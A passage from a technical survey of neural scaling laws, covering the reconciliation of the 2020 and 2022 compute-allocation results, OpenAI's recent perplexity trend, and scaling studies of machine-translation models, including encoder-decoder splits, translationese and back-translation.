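
Pearce and Song found a larger cause in the way the two studies counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, both from the parameters and from the compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Pearce and Song related the two counts by fitting

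total parameters = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. By this formula, a model with 1 million such parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 8 million has 17.5 million. Growth that looks eightfold on the 2020 count is only threefold on the full count. From 1 billion to 8 billion, the full count grows 7.7 times, so the distortion has almost gone. The embeddings make up half of the total at about 10 million other parameters, in the middle of the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

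To see how much of the disagreement this explains, Pearce and Song assumed the 2022 loss formula was true and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models spanning the sizes in the 2020 study. They analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. With constants from a later refit of the formula, the exponent was 0.78. On this account, the exponent falls as models grow, so no single power law fits the whole range. With the refitted constants, it is about 0.61 for models with 100 million non-embedding parameters and 0.54 at a billion, and it settles at 0.51.

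They also trained tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters and 16 tokens of context. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect. Moving from the 2020 procedure to the 2022 one raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. Results from models this small are weak evidence about schedules at larger scale, but they do count against the learning-rate schedule as the main explanation.

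Porian and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes by changing one part of the training procedure at a time, and could reproduce both the 2020 and the 2022 results. They identified three main causes:

1. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute for the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model this layer takes a large share of the work. Looking up the embedding of an input token, by contrast, takes almost none.
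2. Their warm-up was too long for small models. During warm-up, the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens at their batch size. A small model's best run might end before that, so it would never train at the full rate.
3. They used much the same optimizer settings at every scale, although the best batch size and learning rate change with the size of the model.

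The second and third causes made short runs look worse than they needed to, the same kind of bias that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected. In their summary of this work, Li and colleagues list the gradual lowering of the learning rate as another cause, but Porian and colleagues concluded that it was not essential to the 2022 result, in agreement with Pearce and Song. Li and colleagues also point out as a weakness that Porian and colleagues fitted their laws to only 16 training runs and estimated some losses by interpolation.

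The two explanations differ on how much the training settings matter, but both corrections bring the exponent close to one half, so a forecaster has good reason to use the 2022 proportions.

### Refitting the third method

The third method disagreed slightly with the other two, by a margin that grows with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to the fitting procedure, which gave little weight to the runs with the least compute. Besiroglu and colleagues offered another explanation in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the runs from the published charts because DeepMind had never released the raw data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) counts 245 usable points in this reconstruction, from models of 57 million to 16 billion parameters.

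Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published formula fit the reconstructed data poorly and that its reported confidence intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their own fit of the same equation gave E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the best model size grows as the 0.51 power of compute, in line with the first two methods.

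The table applies each set of constants to Gopher's budget. The first row assumes training at the critical batch size.

| Source of the division | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 formulas | 490 billion | 180 billion | 0.4 |
| Gopher as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| 2022 third method, as published | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| 2024 refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
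| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The optimum under the refitted formula is almost exactly the model that DeepMind built. The mistake in the published constants would have done little harm to a developer who used them, because loss changes little with model size near the optimum. By the refitted formula, choosing 40 billion parameters instead of 72 billion raises the loss by only about 0.003 nats.

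Forecasts of the loss itself would have been less accurate. The two sets of constants predict 1.92 and 1.97 nats for the best run on Gopher's budget. With a thousand times as much compute, they predict 1.77 and 1.86, and the first figure is below the irreducible loss in the refit. A scaling study can therefore be a sound guide to dividing compute even when the errors in its loss forecasts are much larger than the gains from dividing it better.

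The floor also explains most of an apparent conflict over how fast loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.057 for total loss, before their correction for batch size, while the refitted formula gives 0.178 for only the reducible part. For total loss, the refitted formula's exponent is about 0.068 at 10^19 operations, 0.038 at 10^21 and 0.014 at Gopher's budget. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a straight line to part of a curve that was already flattening. Pearce and Song recommend that researchers always include a floor and count all parameters.

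### How fitting choices change the answer

Li and colleagues found that such problems are hard to detect in most published scaling laws. Of the 51 papers in their survey, 45 fitted a law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 shared their analysis code. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, and differences in that counting account for much of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 studies.

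The choice of equation also matters. The 2022 formula adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data, whereas the 2020 formula lets the two interact. Li and colleagues recommend fitting the best model size directly, as in the first two methods of 2022, when a researcher only wants to know how to divide compute. A full loss formula has more constants to estimate, which makes the fit less stable. Most of the papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50, and one used only 4. If all the points have similar ratios of tokens to parameters, the true optimum may lie outside the range tested.

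### The fixed recipe

Every forecast in this section assumes that the large run will use the same recipe as the small ones, including the architecture, optimizer, mixture of training text and filtering methods. The constants A, B, α and β describe one recipe, and a better recipe has different constants.

The better architectures that Hestness and colleagues tested helped about equally at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements whose benefit grows with compute. His example is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. In his invented numbers, the design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25, so a developer who tested it only on small models might well discard it.

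An old scaling law is still useful after the recipe changes, as a baseline for measuring the improvement. In Davidson's example, a company trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and according to the old law, the previous recipe would have needed 10^26 to reach the same loss. The new recipe is therefore about three times as efficient at that scale. To find out how much of this gain depends on scale, the company trains the new recipe with last year's smaller budget and compares the result with the old law again, which gives a gain of 2.5 times.

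### OpenAI's losses since 2022

In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of losses that no scaling law assuming a fixed training recipe would have predicted. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that progress in training better predictors of text is the key to understanding progress in AI, and released the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the trend with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They calculated that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 per year before then and by 0.156 per year afterwards.

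Mowshowitz reports that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. Loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

If the recipe stays the same and compute grows by the same factor every year, the curve should bend the other way. The reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. To make the loss fall seven times as fast with the same recipe, a developer would have to raise the yearly growth factor to roughly the seventh power. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 16,000-fold. METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*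 (Techkoll, 2026). Even a fourfold speed-up would require compute to grow 256-fold a year.

So either the recipe improved, compute had not been growing steadily before 2026, or something is wrong with the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the held-out set is small. All 13 models were tested on the same code, so an unrepresentative sample would probably shift the whole series up or down more than it would create a bend.

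The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that a backlog of improvements explains most of the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of computing hardware kept growing. Once it solved the problem, it could use the improvements and the hardware together. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left enough time for a few successively larger runs. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without claiming certainty, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

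Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check. If the bend came from a backlog at OpenAI, a company that had kept improving its pretraining throughout should show a smaller bend. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR suggests the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling all along. That supports the backlog explanation for some of OpenAI's speed-up, but does not rule out a general acceleration in pretraining research, which could have affected both companies.

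METR's researchers have also tried to explain why two broad indices of model capability show no matching bend. According to Techkoll, they hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem. Improvements in that skill could have raised test scores during the years when the base models' loss hardly moved.

We cannot separate the effects of compute and the recipe using the published series. OpenAI could separate them by publishing the compute behind each model, or by training its 2026 recipe on a 2023 budget, as in Davidson's method. If a backlog caused the bend, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, and a forecast that extends the recent rate of 0.156 a year would predict far too large a drop. If researchers are now improving the recipe faster than before, laws fitted to the older models will predict losses that are too high.

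## Predicting translation loss from model size and data

Researchers first tested scaling laws on Transformer translation models in 2021. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small models on varying amounts of text and found that the 2020 law for size and data still worked with new exponents. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained models up to about 50 times as large at Google and needed a different law, because the total number of parameters did not predict their loss.

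### Why translation is a hard test

The 2020 laws describe a model's size with one number, but an encoder-decoder model needs two, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. Translation researchers kept the encoder-decoder design after most developers of general language models had dropped it. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 of the 17 entries to a 2023 translation competition were encoder-decoder systems.

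Translation is also a conditional task. The source sentence determines most of the translation's content, so the loss per token is low. Google's English–German models typically had losses between 0.6 and 1.2 nats, depending on the test set, while the 2020 formula gives about 2.3 nats for the largest language model in that study. This comparison is rough because the tokenizers differ. But a model with a low loss may be close to its floor, where a law without a floor, like those of 2020, soon becomes inaccurate.

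Some of the remaining loss arises because a sentence has many correct translations. A translator could turn the German sentence "Das wusste ich nicht" into "I didn't know that" or "That was news to me". Suppose a model gives the first version a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Its loss on the whole sentence is 0.36 nats if the translator wrote the first version and 1.20 nats if they wrote the second, even though the model is the same. The loss therefore depends on the reference translator's habits. Ghorbani and colleagues contrast a translator who works almost word for word with one who considers each translation a work of art, and suggest that larger models may bring less improvement on the first translator's text.

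### Small models with limited data

Gordon and colleagues studied translation into English from German, Russian and Chinese. Their training text came from news commentary, parliamentary proceedings, web pages and film subtitles. They repeatedly halved each collection, down to about a thousandth of its full size, and trained Transformers with 393,000 to 56 million non-embedding parameters on the subsets. Each model had as many encoder layers as decoder layers, so one number was still enough to describe its size.

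They then fitted Kaplan and colleagues' joint law for model size and data, measuring data in bytes instead of tokens. The law matched the losses well for all three language pairs. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the exponents and assume that the model is large enough for data to be the only limit.

| Task | Sentence pairs | Size exponent αN | Data exponent αD | Fall in loss when data double | Growth in data needed to halve the loss |
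|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 28.3 million | 0.13 | 0.35 | 22% | 7 times |
| Russian to English | 51.1 million | 0.11 | 0.38 | 23% | 6 times |
| Chinese to English | 35.9 million | 0.12 | 0.43 | 26% | 5 times |
| Language modelling, 2020 laws | none | 0.076 | 0.095 | 6% | 1,500 times |

More data helped these translation models far more than it helped the language models of 2020. The gap is much smaller for model size, where doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 7% to 9% for translation models and 5% for language models.

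Large gains from data require a big enough model. When the law's size and data terms are equal, doubling the data lowers the German–English loss by about 10% instead of 22%. To keep the two terms equal, a translation model 8 times as large needs about twice as much data, compared with about 5 times as much under the 2020 law for language models.

Gordon and colleagues don't explain the size of their exponents. Part of the gap with the 2020 study may come from the range of data they covered. Their main experiments began with about 5 MB of text, while the smallest dataset in the 2020 study had roughly 90 MB. If the loss has a floor, a power law fitted to the total loss looks steeper when data are scarce, because more of the loss is still reducible. Gordon and colleagues also used one learning rate for all their models, which they chose after a brief search at a medium size. If that rate was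 a poor choice for the smallest or largest models, it would distort the size exponent.

### Forecasting from a few percent of the data

A forecaster has only the small runs, so Gordon and colleagues repeated the fit using only models trained on small subsets of the data. The table compares the new exponents with those from the full data. The last column shows the calculated error in predicted loss at full data due to the difference in the data exponent alone. This calculation assumes that the law is exactly right for the largest subset in the fit and that only data limits the model.

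| Source language | Largest subset in the fit | Change in size exponent | Change in data exponent | Resulting error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12.5% | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| German | 6.25% | 0.009 | 0.016 | 4.5% |
| Russian | 6.25% | 0.014 | 0.013 | 3.7% |
| Russian | 3.125% | 0.024 | 0.026 | 9.4% |
| Chinese | 6.25% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.8% |
| Chinese | 3.125% | 0.006 | 0.009 | 3.2% |

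For Chinese, about 3% of the data was enough to recover both exponents almost exactly. For Russian, using the same share changed the size exponent by 0.024, more than a fifth of its value of 0.11. A forecaster could not have told from the small runs which case applied.

The exponents are also easier to reuse than the constants. Gordon and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier set of Japanese–English models and found that the vocabulary and the number of layers affected the constant for model size, Nc, but hardly changed the exponent αN. They list the constants for their own three language pairs as logarithms but don't give the base. For 5 MB of German–English text and a model of unlimited size, the constants give a loss of about 0.5 nats if the logarithms are natural and more than 200 if they are decimal. Neither is close to the measured losses, which reached 7.8 nats for slightly smaller datasets.

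### The breakdown below 5 MB

Some languages have only 5 MB of translated text, or about 40,000 sentence pairs. When Gordon and colleagues experimented with less than this, the data law failed. The loss should have kept rising as they removed data, but it levelled off at about 7.8 nats.

To find the cause, Gordon and colleagues compared this figure with the loss of a unigram model, which gives each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. A unigram model of the English side scored about 7 nats, so the translation models were doing slightly worse than a model that ignores the source sentence. Gordon and colleagues suspect that the translation models had learned little besides token frequencies. These frequencies change little when a dataset shrinks, which would explain why the loss stopped rising.

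The vocabulary of 30,000 tokens made the problem worse. Around half of those tokens never appeared in a dataset of about 5 MB, though nearly all appeared in one of 10 MB. Gordon and colleagues switched to a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, which breaks rare words into fragments that occur often enough to learn from. The losses then followed a power law again, even below 5 MB.

They do not regard this as conclusive evidence for their explanation, but they draw two practical rules from it. A forecaster should not extrapolate from a model whose loss is close to or above that of a unigram model, or from a dataset that contains less than half of the vocabulary. Both checks take little compute because they need only token counts. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that their law failed on their smallest dataset, but they attributed this to overfitting very early in training.

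### Separate variables for the encoder and decoder

Ghorbani and colleagues trained their models on enough data, and for long enough, that model size was the main limit on loss. Their English–German training set held 2.2 billion sentence pairs from the web, or about 55 billion tokens. They trained each model for 500,000 steps, close to the point where its loss stopped falling.

They varied model size by adding layers of a fixed width. They deepened the encoder from 2 to 64 layers with the decoder fixed at 6, the decoder from 2 to 64 with the encoder fixed at 6, and both together. An encoder layer has about 20 million parameters, and a decoder layer has about 25 million because it also has parameters for using the encoder's output. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2022) later published an extended version under the same title, with about 200 models and with translation between English and Chinese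 as well as German.

The first fit was an ordinary power law with a floor, using the total number of parameters. On a pair of web test sets, it accounted for 78.8% of the variation in loss on the first and 96.8% on the second. The errors were systematic because models with deep encoders and models with deep decoders lay on two different curves, and the single fitted curve had to pass between them. Such a law predicts the same loss for two models of equal size, even if one has nearly all its parameters in the encoder and the other in the decoder.

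The law that Ghorbani and colleagues proposed instead is

L(Ne, Nd) = α · (N̄e / Ne)^pe · (N̄d / Nd)^pd + L∞

Ne and Nd are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and the decoder, and pe and pd are their exponents. In the baseline model, which has 6 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, the parameter counts are N̄e = 126 million and N̄d = 151 million. For that baseline, both fractions equal 1, so α is its reducible loss. The researchers fitted α, pe, pd and the irreducible loss L∞ separately for every test set. The new law accounted for 99.4% of the variation on both web test sets, and its largest error was 0.009 nats.

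The next table applies the formula to three models of about 1.5 billion parameters, using invented exponents of 0.2 for the encoder and 0.3 for the decoder.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Total parameters | Reducible loss, as a share of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 1.49 billion | 62% |
| 6 | 56 | 1.54 billion | 51% |
| 32 | 32 | 1.48 billion | 43% |

The balanced model does best because the two factors multiply. Each doubling of one part removes the same percentage of the reducible loss but requires twice as many additional parameters as the doubling before it, so spreading the growth over both parts lowers the loss more than concentrating it in one.

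Because the formula multiplies the encoder and decoder terms, it implies that a large enough encoder could remove all of the reducible loss even with a tiny decoder. No one has tested such extreme models, so a forecaster should not rely on the formula for them. The formula also gives an infinite loss if the encoder or the decoder has no parameters, which is one reason the researchers do not expect it to be accurate for small models.

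### The best split

The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of parameters, B, between the two parts. Only the reducible loss depends on the split, and its logarithm is a constant minus pe · ln Ne minus pd · ln Nd. One more parameter in the encoder lowers this logarithm by pe / Ne, and one more in the decoder lowers it by pd / Nd. If the first amount is larger, moving a parameter from the decoder to the encoder reduces the loss, and if the second is larger, the opposite move does. At the best split the two are equal, so

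Ne / Nd = pe / pd

Since the two parts add up to B, the encoder should get B · pe / (pe + pd) and the decoder B · pd / (pe + pd). With the invented exponents above, that is 40% for the encoder and 60% for the decoder.

If the split stays the same as the model grows, the formula reduces to a power law in the total number of parameters, with exponent pe + pd and a floor. A poor split raises the constant in front of the power law but doesn't change the exponent. A law based on total size can therefore work well for models that all have the same proportions, as it did for Gordon and colleagues.

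On every test set, the decoder exponent was larger than the encoder exponent, so more than half of the parameters should go to the decoder. In practice, many developers did the opposite and combined a deep encoder with a shallow decoder. Such a model is faster because the encoder processes the source sentence only once, while the decoder runs again for each token it generates. Ghorbani and colleagues warn that this design may increase the loss, although they also found that deeper encoders gave better translations at the same loss.

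The exact split of parameters between encoder and decoder matters little, although very lopsided models do much worse. A model with equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers has about 55% of its parameters in the decoder, and the researchers could barely distinguish its performance from the optimum. With the invented exponents, the model with 32 layers in each part has a reducible loss only 0.3% above the best possible for its size.

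Most developers of general language models now use decoder-only designs, so the split between encoder and decoder no longer concerns them. Dropping the encoder does not seem to have changed how fast loss falls. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model with about 150 million to 8 billion parameters and found similar scaling exponents, though the decoder-only models usually reached a lower loss for the same compute.

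### Predictions for new models

A formula with four fitted constants may match the data it was fitted to and still predict badly. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore fitted the law only to models whose encoder or decoder had 6 layers, then used it to predict the losses of models whose encoder and decoder were equally deep. On the two web test sets, the predictions accounted for 99.8% of the variation, and the largest error was 0.008 nats. Repeating a training run with a different random seed changed the loss by about 0.003 nats (one standard deviation), so the largest error was not far above the noise.

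In the 2022 version, they also randomly chose ten combinations of encoder and decoder depth, such as 3 encoder layers with 21 decoder layers, and 39 encoder layers with 4 decoder layers. The correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.993 on the first web test set and 0.999 on the second.

These are strong results for predicting the effect of shape, but a weaker test of extrapolation to larger models. The largest model in the test had 2.96 billion parameters outside the embeddings, only 1.7 times as many as the largest model in the fit. Neither its encoder nor its decoder was deeper than those the researchers had already used. By comparison, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 drew on some runs that used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

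All these models had layers of the same width. Ghorbani and colleagues also trained models with wider or narrower layers and found that most came within 1% or 2% of the predicted loss. That error, about 0.01 to 0.02 nats, is not negligible, because the ten random models differed by only about 0.1 nats on the same kind of test. Below 100 million parameters, the errors grew and the shape of the model mattered more.

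The models of Gordon and colleagues are all smaller than that, which may also explain why their law has no term for irreducible loss. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that such small models never came close enough to this loss to reveal it. Leaving it out becomes risky at a larger scale. According to the German–English data law, going from 28.3 million sentence pairs to Google's 2.2 billion would lower the loss by 78% if the model were large enough, and still more data would take it towards zero. Gordon and colleagues measured the effect of data only for small models, and Ghorbani and colleagues measured the effect of size only with plentiful data, so neither study provides a tested law for a large translation model with little training data.

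### Translationese and the two kinds of test set

Researchers usually build a translation test set by taking sentences originally written in one language and hiring a translator to put them into the other. The original language had a large effect on the scaling curves.

In a source-original test set for English-to-German translation, a translator has put natural English sentences into German, and the model is scored on how well it predicts the translator's German. In a target-original test set, a translator has put natural German sentences into English, and the model must predict the original German from the translated English.

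Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than text written directly in a language, which makes it easier to predict. Linguists call the typical features of translated text translationese. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that a model needs little capacity to learn translated text and much more to learn the variety of natural writing.

Their results fit this explanation. The baseline model had 277 million parameters outside the embeddings. Making it 2.5 times as large, about 690 million parameters, was enough to bring the reducible loss below 0.05 nats on every source-original test set. They estimated that the target-original sets would require a model 11 times as large as the baseline, about 3 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest model they trained. They conclude that growth beyond a few hundred million parameters brings no benefit on source-original text, while the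 loss on target-original text kept falling over the whole range.

Source-original and target-original test sets had very different exponents even when they came from the same domains, including news and the web, so subject matter does not explain the difference.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss differs between kinds of text by a roughly constant amount, which a forecaster could measure once and reuse. This shortcut can fail in translation. Suppose a baseline model has a reducible loss of 0.1 nats on both source-original and target-original test sets, and that this loss falls to 0.05 after the model grows 2.5-fold for the source-original set and 11-fold for the target-original set. The scaling exponents are then 0.76 and 0.29. After 11-fold growth, a forecaster who assumed a constant gap would expect a reducible loss of 0.016 nats on the target-original set instead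 of 0.05. The error of 0.034 nats is small in absolute terms but about ten times the variation between random seeds.

The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Kaplan and colleagues varied the subject and style of the text, but most of it was natural writing, as far as anyone knows. They also compared total losses that were far above any floor. Differences in how quickly the reducible part of the loss shrinks are easier to see when a model is close to its floor, as the translation models were.

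Other evidence also suggests that translationese does not have a large effect on the exponent. In *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation*, Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) split a standard English–French test set by the original language of its sentences. The exponents for the two halves often differed by less than 0.05. The halves differed mainly in irreducible loss, which was higher for sentences originally written in the target language.

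A difference of 0.05 matters, since it changes the reducible loss by about 11% for every tenfold increase in model size, but it is much smaller than the 2021 results would suggest. Part of the reason may be that the English–French models had only 41 million sentence pairs, a setting the researchers describe as limited by data. Larger models overfit in this setting, which could hide a difference in how the two halves respond to model size. The 2021 study is the better guide when text is plentiful, but with a smaller dataset, a forecaster should fit an exponent to each kind of test set before assuming that the exponents differ.

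### Other languages and a larger jump in size

Two later studies tested how far a fitted translation law applies under other conditions. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained more than 200 models, most of them on two language pairs at once. They enlarged the encoder and decoder in proportion, so a power law in total model size, plus a floor, was enough to fit the loss. When they changed each language pair's share of the training mix, only the power law's multiplier changed noticeably. The exponent and floor for each pair stayed about the same, so a developer could measure them on a single-pair model and reuse them.

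Caillaut and colleagues had less success with six decoder-only translation models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on eight European languages. A law fitted to English–French did not describe English–German, and laws fitted to general text did not describe financial documents. Their models had a lower loss when translating English into German than into French, even though the training data contained nearly twice as many English–French pairs.

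They also tried to predict the loss of their largest model from the smaller ones, an almost sevenfold jump in size. A law based on size alone, fitted to all five smaller models, was far off. The prediction was good when they left out the 610-million-parameter model. A forecast that depends so heavily on one run is unreliable, and this dependence is common when a curve with three constants is fitted to four or five points. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022, which includes the amount of data, gave a much closer prediction from the same five models but also failed when fitted to fewer.

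The training recipe may have contributed to the miss. Caillaut and colleagues had to lower the learning rate tenfold for their two largest models because training was unstable, so the small runs and the large one were not trained in quite the same way. Even so, forecasters face a similar situation in practice, because they fit laws to a few small models and the large model may need different settings. Caillaut and colleagues think that laws fitted to models of up to 10 billion parameters might still work for one of 70 billion but could be completely wrong for one of 500 billion.

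## How training data and architecture change the translation curves

A scaling law's forecasts need correcting if the developer later changes the training text or the network. If only the multiplying constant changes, the correction is simple, because the change has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor at any scale. If the exponent changes, the effect grows with scale, so small experiments underestimate it.

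Suppose loss falls as the 0.28 power of the number of sentence pairs. One hypothetical improvement lowers the loss by 10% at every dataset size. Another leaves the loss of the smallest run unchanged but raises the exponent to 0.35. The table shows how many times as much data the original recipe would need to match each improvement.

| Sentence pairs (smallest run = 1) | To match the 10% gain | To match the higher exponent |
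|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | the same amount |
| 10 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1.5 times | 5.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 times | 32 times |

A researcher who tested both on less than about 4.5 times the smallest dataset would choose the 10% gain, which is the wrong choice for a large run.

### A data law for large translation models

To find out which changes affect the exponent, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, measured 20 scaling curves, each with ten dataset sizes. Their main English–German experiments used between 500,000 and 512 million sentence pairs. For a model of fixed size, they fitted

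L(D) = A · (1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, A is the multiplying constant, p is the exponent, and K represents the limit set by the model.

With little data, 1/D is much larger than K, and the loss falls as D^(−p). At p = 0.285, the exponent found for several architectures, doubling the data lowers the loss by 18%. With a lot of data, the loss approaches A · K^p, and its gap above that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D. The transition comes at about D = 1/K. For the baseline model, with 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers, K was 0.057, so the transition comes at about 18 million sentence pairs. Beyond that, a larger model helps more than additional text.

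Five models with different proportions of encoder and decoder, from 170 million to 800 million parameters, had the same A and p and differed only in K. Bansal and colleagues could therefore calculate K from the 2021 encoder-decoder law, which gave them a joint law for data and model size in large translation models. The joint law accurately predicted the losses of a model shape they had left out of the fit, but that shape was the smallest of the five, so the test provides little evidence about extrapolation to larger models.

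Data exponents were similar for source-original and target-original test sets, although model-size exponents differed. A forecaster may therefore be able to reuse a data exponent across test sets.

### Architecture, noise and filtering

Bansal and colleagues compared three networks of about 300 million parameters: the usual encoder-decoder Transformer, a hybrid with an LSTM decoder, and a decoder-only Transformer. They also added noise to clean training text by replacing 10% of the characters at random, deleting 15% of the words and mismatching 10% of the sentence pairs. Some runs had noise in the English source and others in the German target. They tested two filters on ParaCrawl, a public collection of translated web pages. Bicleaner scores each pair with rules and a classifier, and contrastive data selection (CDS) compares the losses of two translation models, one tuned on trusted text.

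In each of these comparisons, one exponent fitted all three curves. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published constants. Each group of three starts with the baseline setup, and losses are comparable only within a group.

| Setup | Shared exponent | Data needed for the same loss, when data are scarce | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder Transformer | 0.285 | 1 | 0.87 |
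| Hybrid with LSTM decoder | 0.285 | 1.1 times | 0.97 |
| Decoder-only Transformer | 0.285 | 0.75 times | 0.97 |
| Clean text | 0.296 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Noise in the source | 0.296 | 1.5 times | 1.00 |
| Noise in the target | 0.296 | 3.2 times | 1.98 |
| Web text, Bicleaner filter | 0.278 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Web text, CDS filter | 0.278 | 1.2 times | 0.99 |
| Web text, unfiltered | 0.278 | 1.8 times | 0.98 |

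More data can make up for a slightly worse architecture, as Bansal and colleagues conclude, but only while data are scarce. By their constants, more text alone never brings the hybrid's loss below 0.97, so the hybrid would also need more parameters to match an encoder-decoder model trained on more than about 37 million sentence pairs. Noise in the target text is worse still, since it more than doubles the loss the model ends up with.

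Filtering, by contrast, mainly saves compute by letting a model reach a given loss with fewer pairs, since all three versions of the web text lead to nearly the same final loss. When data is scarce, filtering can raise the loss. Bicleaner removed about 60% of ParaCrawl. If it removed the same share of a collection of 2.5 million pairs, the constants give a loss of 2.17 for training on the remaining million, compared with 1.98 for training on the unfiltered collection.

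The shared exponents are less certain than they look. Retraining on different samples of the data changed the loss by up to 2%, and a simulation by Bansal and colleagues showed that variation of this size gives the exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. A real difference of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed, yet it would change the loss by about 15% over a thousandfold increase in data. The exponent also depends on tuning. The researchers used a single rate of dropout, a method that limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. When they chose the best rate for each dataset size instead, the exponent fell from 0.27 to 0.23. That drop is more than half as large as the one change in exponent that they consider real, though they describe it as relatively minor.

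### Training on machine-made translations

That change came from back-translation. A developer who wants to train an English–German system but is short of translated text can have another model translate ordinary German text into English, then train on the resulting pairs of machine-made English and natural German.

Bansal and colleagues back-translated the German side of their usual training data with four models of different sizes. The exponent fell from 0.27 for the original pairs to about 0.20. When data are scarce, halving the loss therefore takes about 32 times as much back-translated text, but only about 13 times as much original text. A larger back-translation model improved the constants, lowering the loss by about 5% at a million pairs and about 13% with unlimited data, but it did not restore the exponent.

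Back-translation affected the exponent and random noise did not, probably because a translation model's errors are systematic. Random typing errors are unrelated to a sentence's meaning, so a model can in principle average them out if it sees enough examples. But a translation model that never saw a sentence about animals in training will tend to make the same mistakes whenever animals come up, and generating more text with it only repeats them. Bansal and colleagues draw this distinction, but they did not test other kinds of systematic error.

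Ghorbani and colleagues had already found a more serious problem when they varied model size instead of the amount of data. They collected German web documents, screened out machine-written ones, and back-translated the rest into English with a 380-million-parameter model, which gave them about 2.2 billion training pairs. As they trained larger models on these pairs, the training loss kept falling, but the test loss rose on every test set beyond about 400 million parameters.

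They suspect that the limit depends on the size of the model that made the data, and that a developer who wants to train a large model on back-translated text needs an equally large model to produce it. The limit is close to the size of their back-translation model, but they tried only one such model, so this could be a coincidence. The later experiment by Bansal and colleagues does not settle the question, because they varied the back-translation model but trained the same 6-layer baseline each time, which has fewer than 400 million parameters.

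A power law with a floor can flatten but never rise. A forecaster who fitted one to models of up to 300 million parameters would see the loss falling as expected and have no warning that a billion-parameter model might do worse.

Forward translation does the reverse, pairing natural English with machine-made German. Ghorbani and colleagues used a model of about 327 million parameters to produce another 2.2 billion such pairs. Even the smallest models trained on them reached a loss of roughly 0.16 nats, far below the usual range for their test sets, and showed signs of overfitting. Like human translations, machine-written German takes little capacity to predict. A very low training loss may therefore indicate machine-made targets, and adding parameters will not help much with such data. Developers often collect both kinds of text unintentionally, because web pages contain a lot of machine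 translation.

### Several languages in one model

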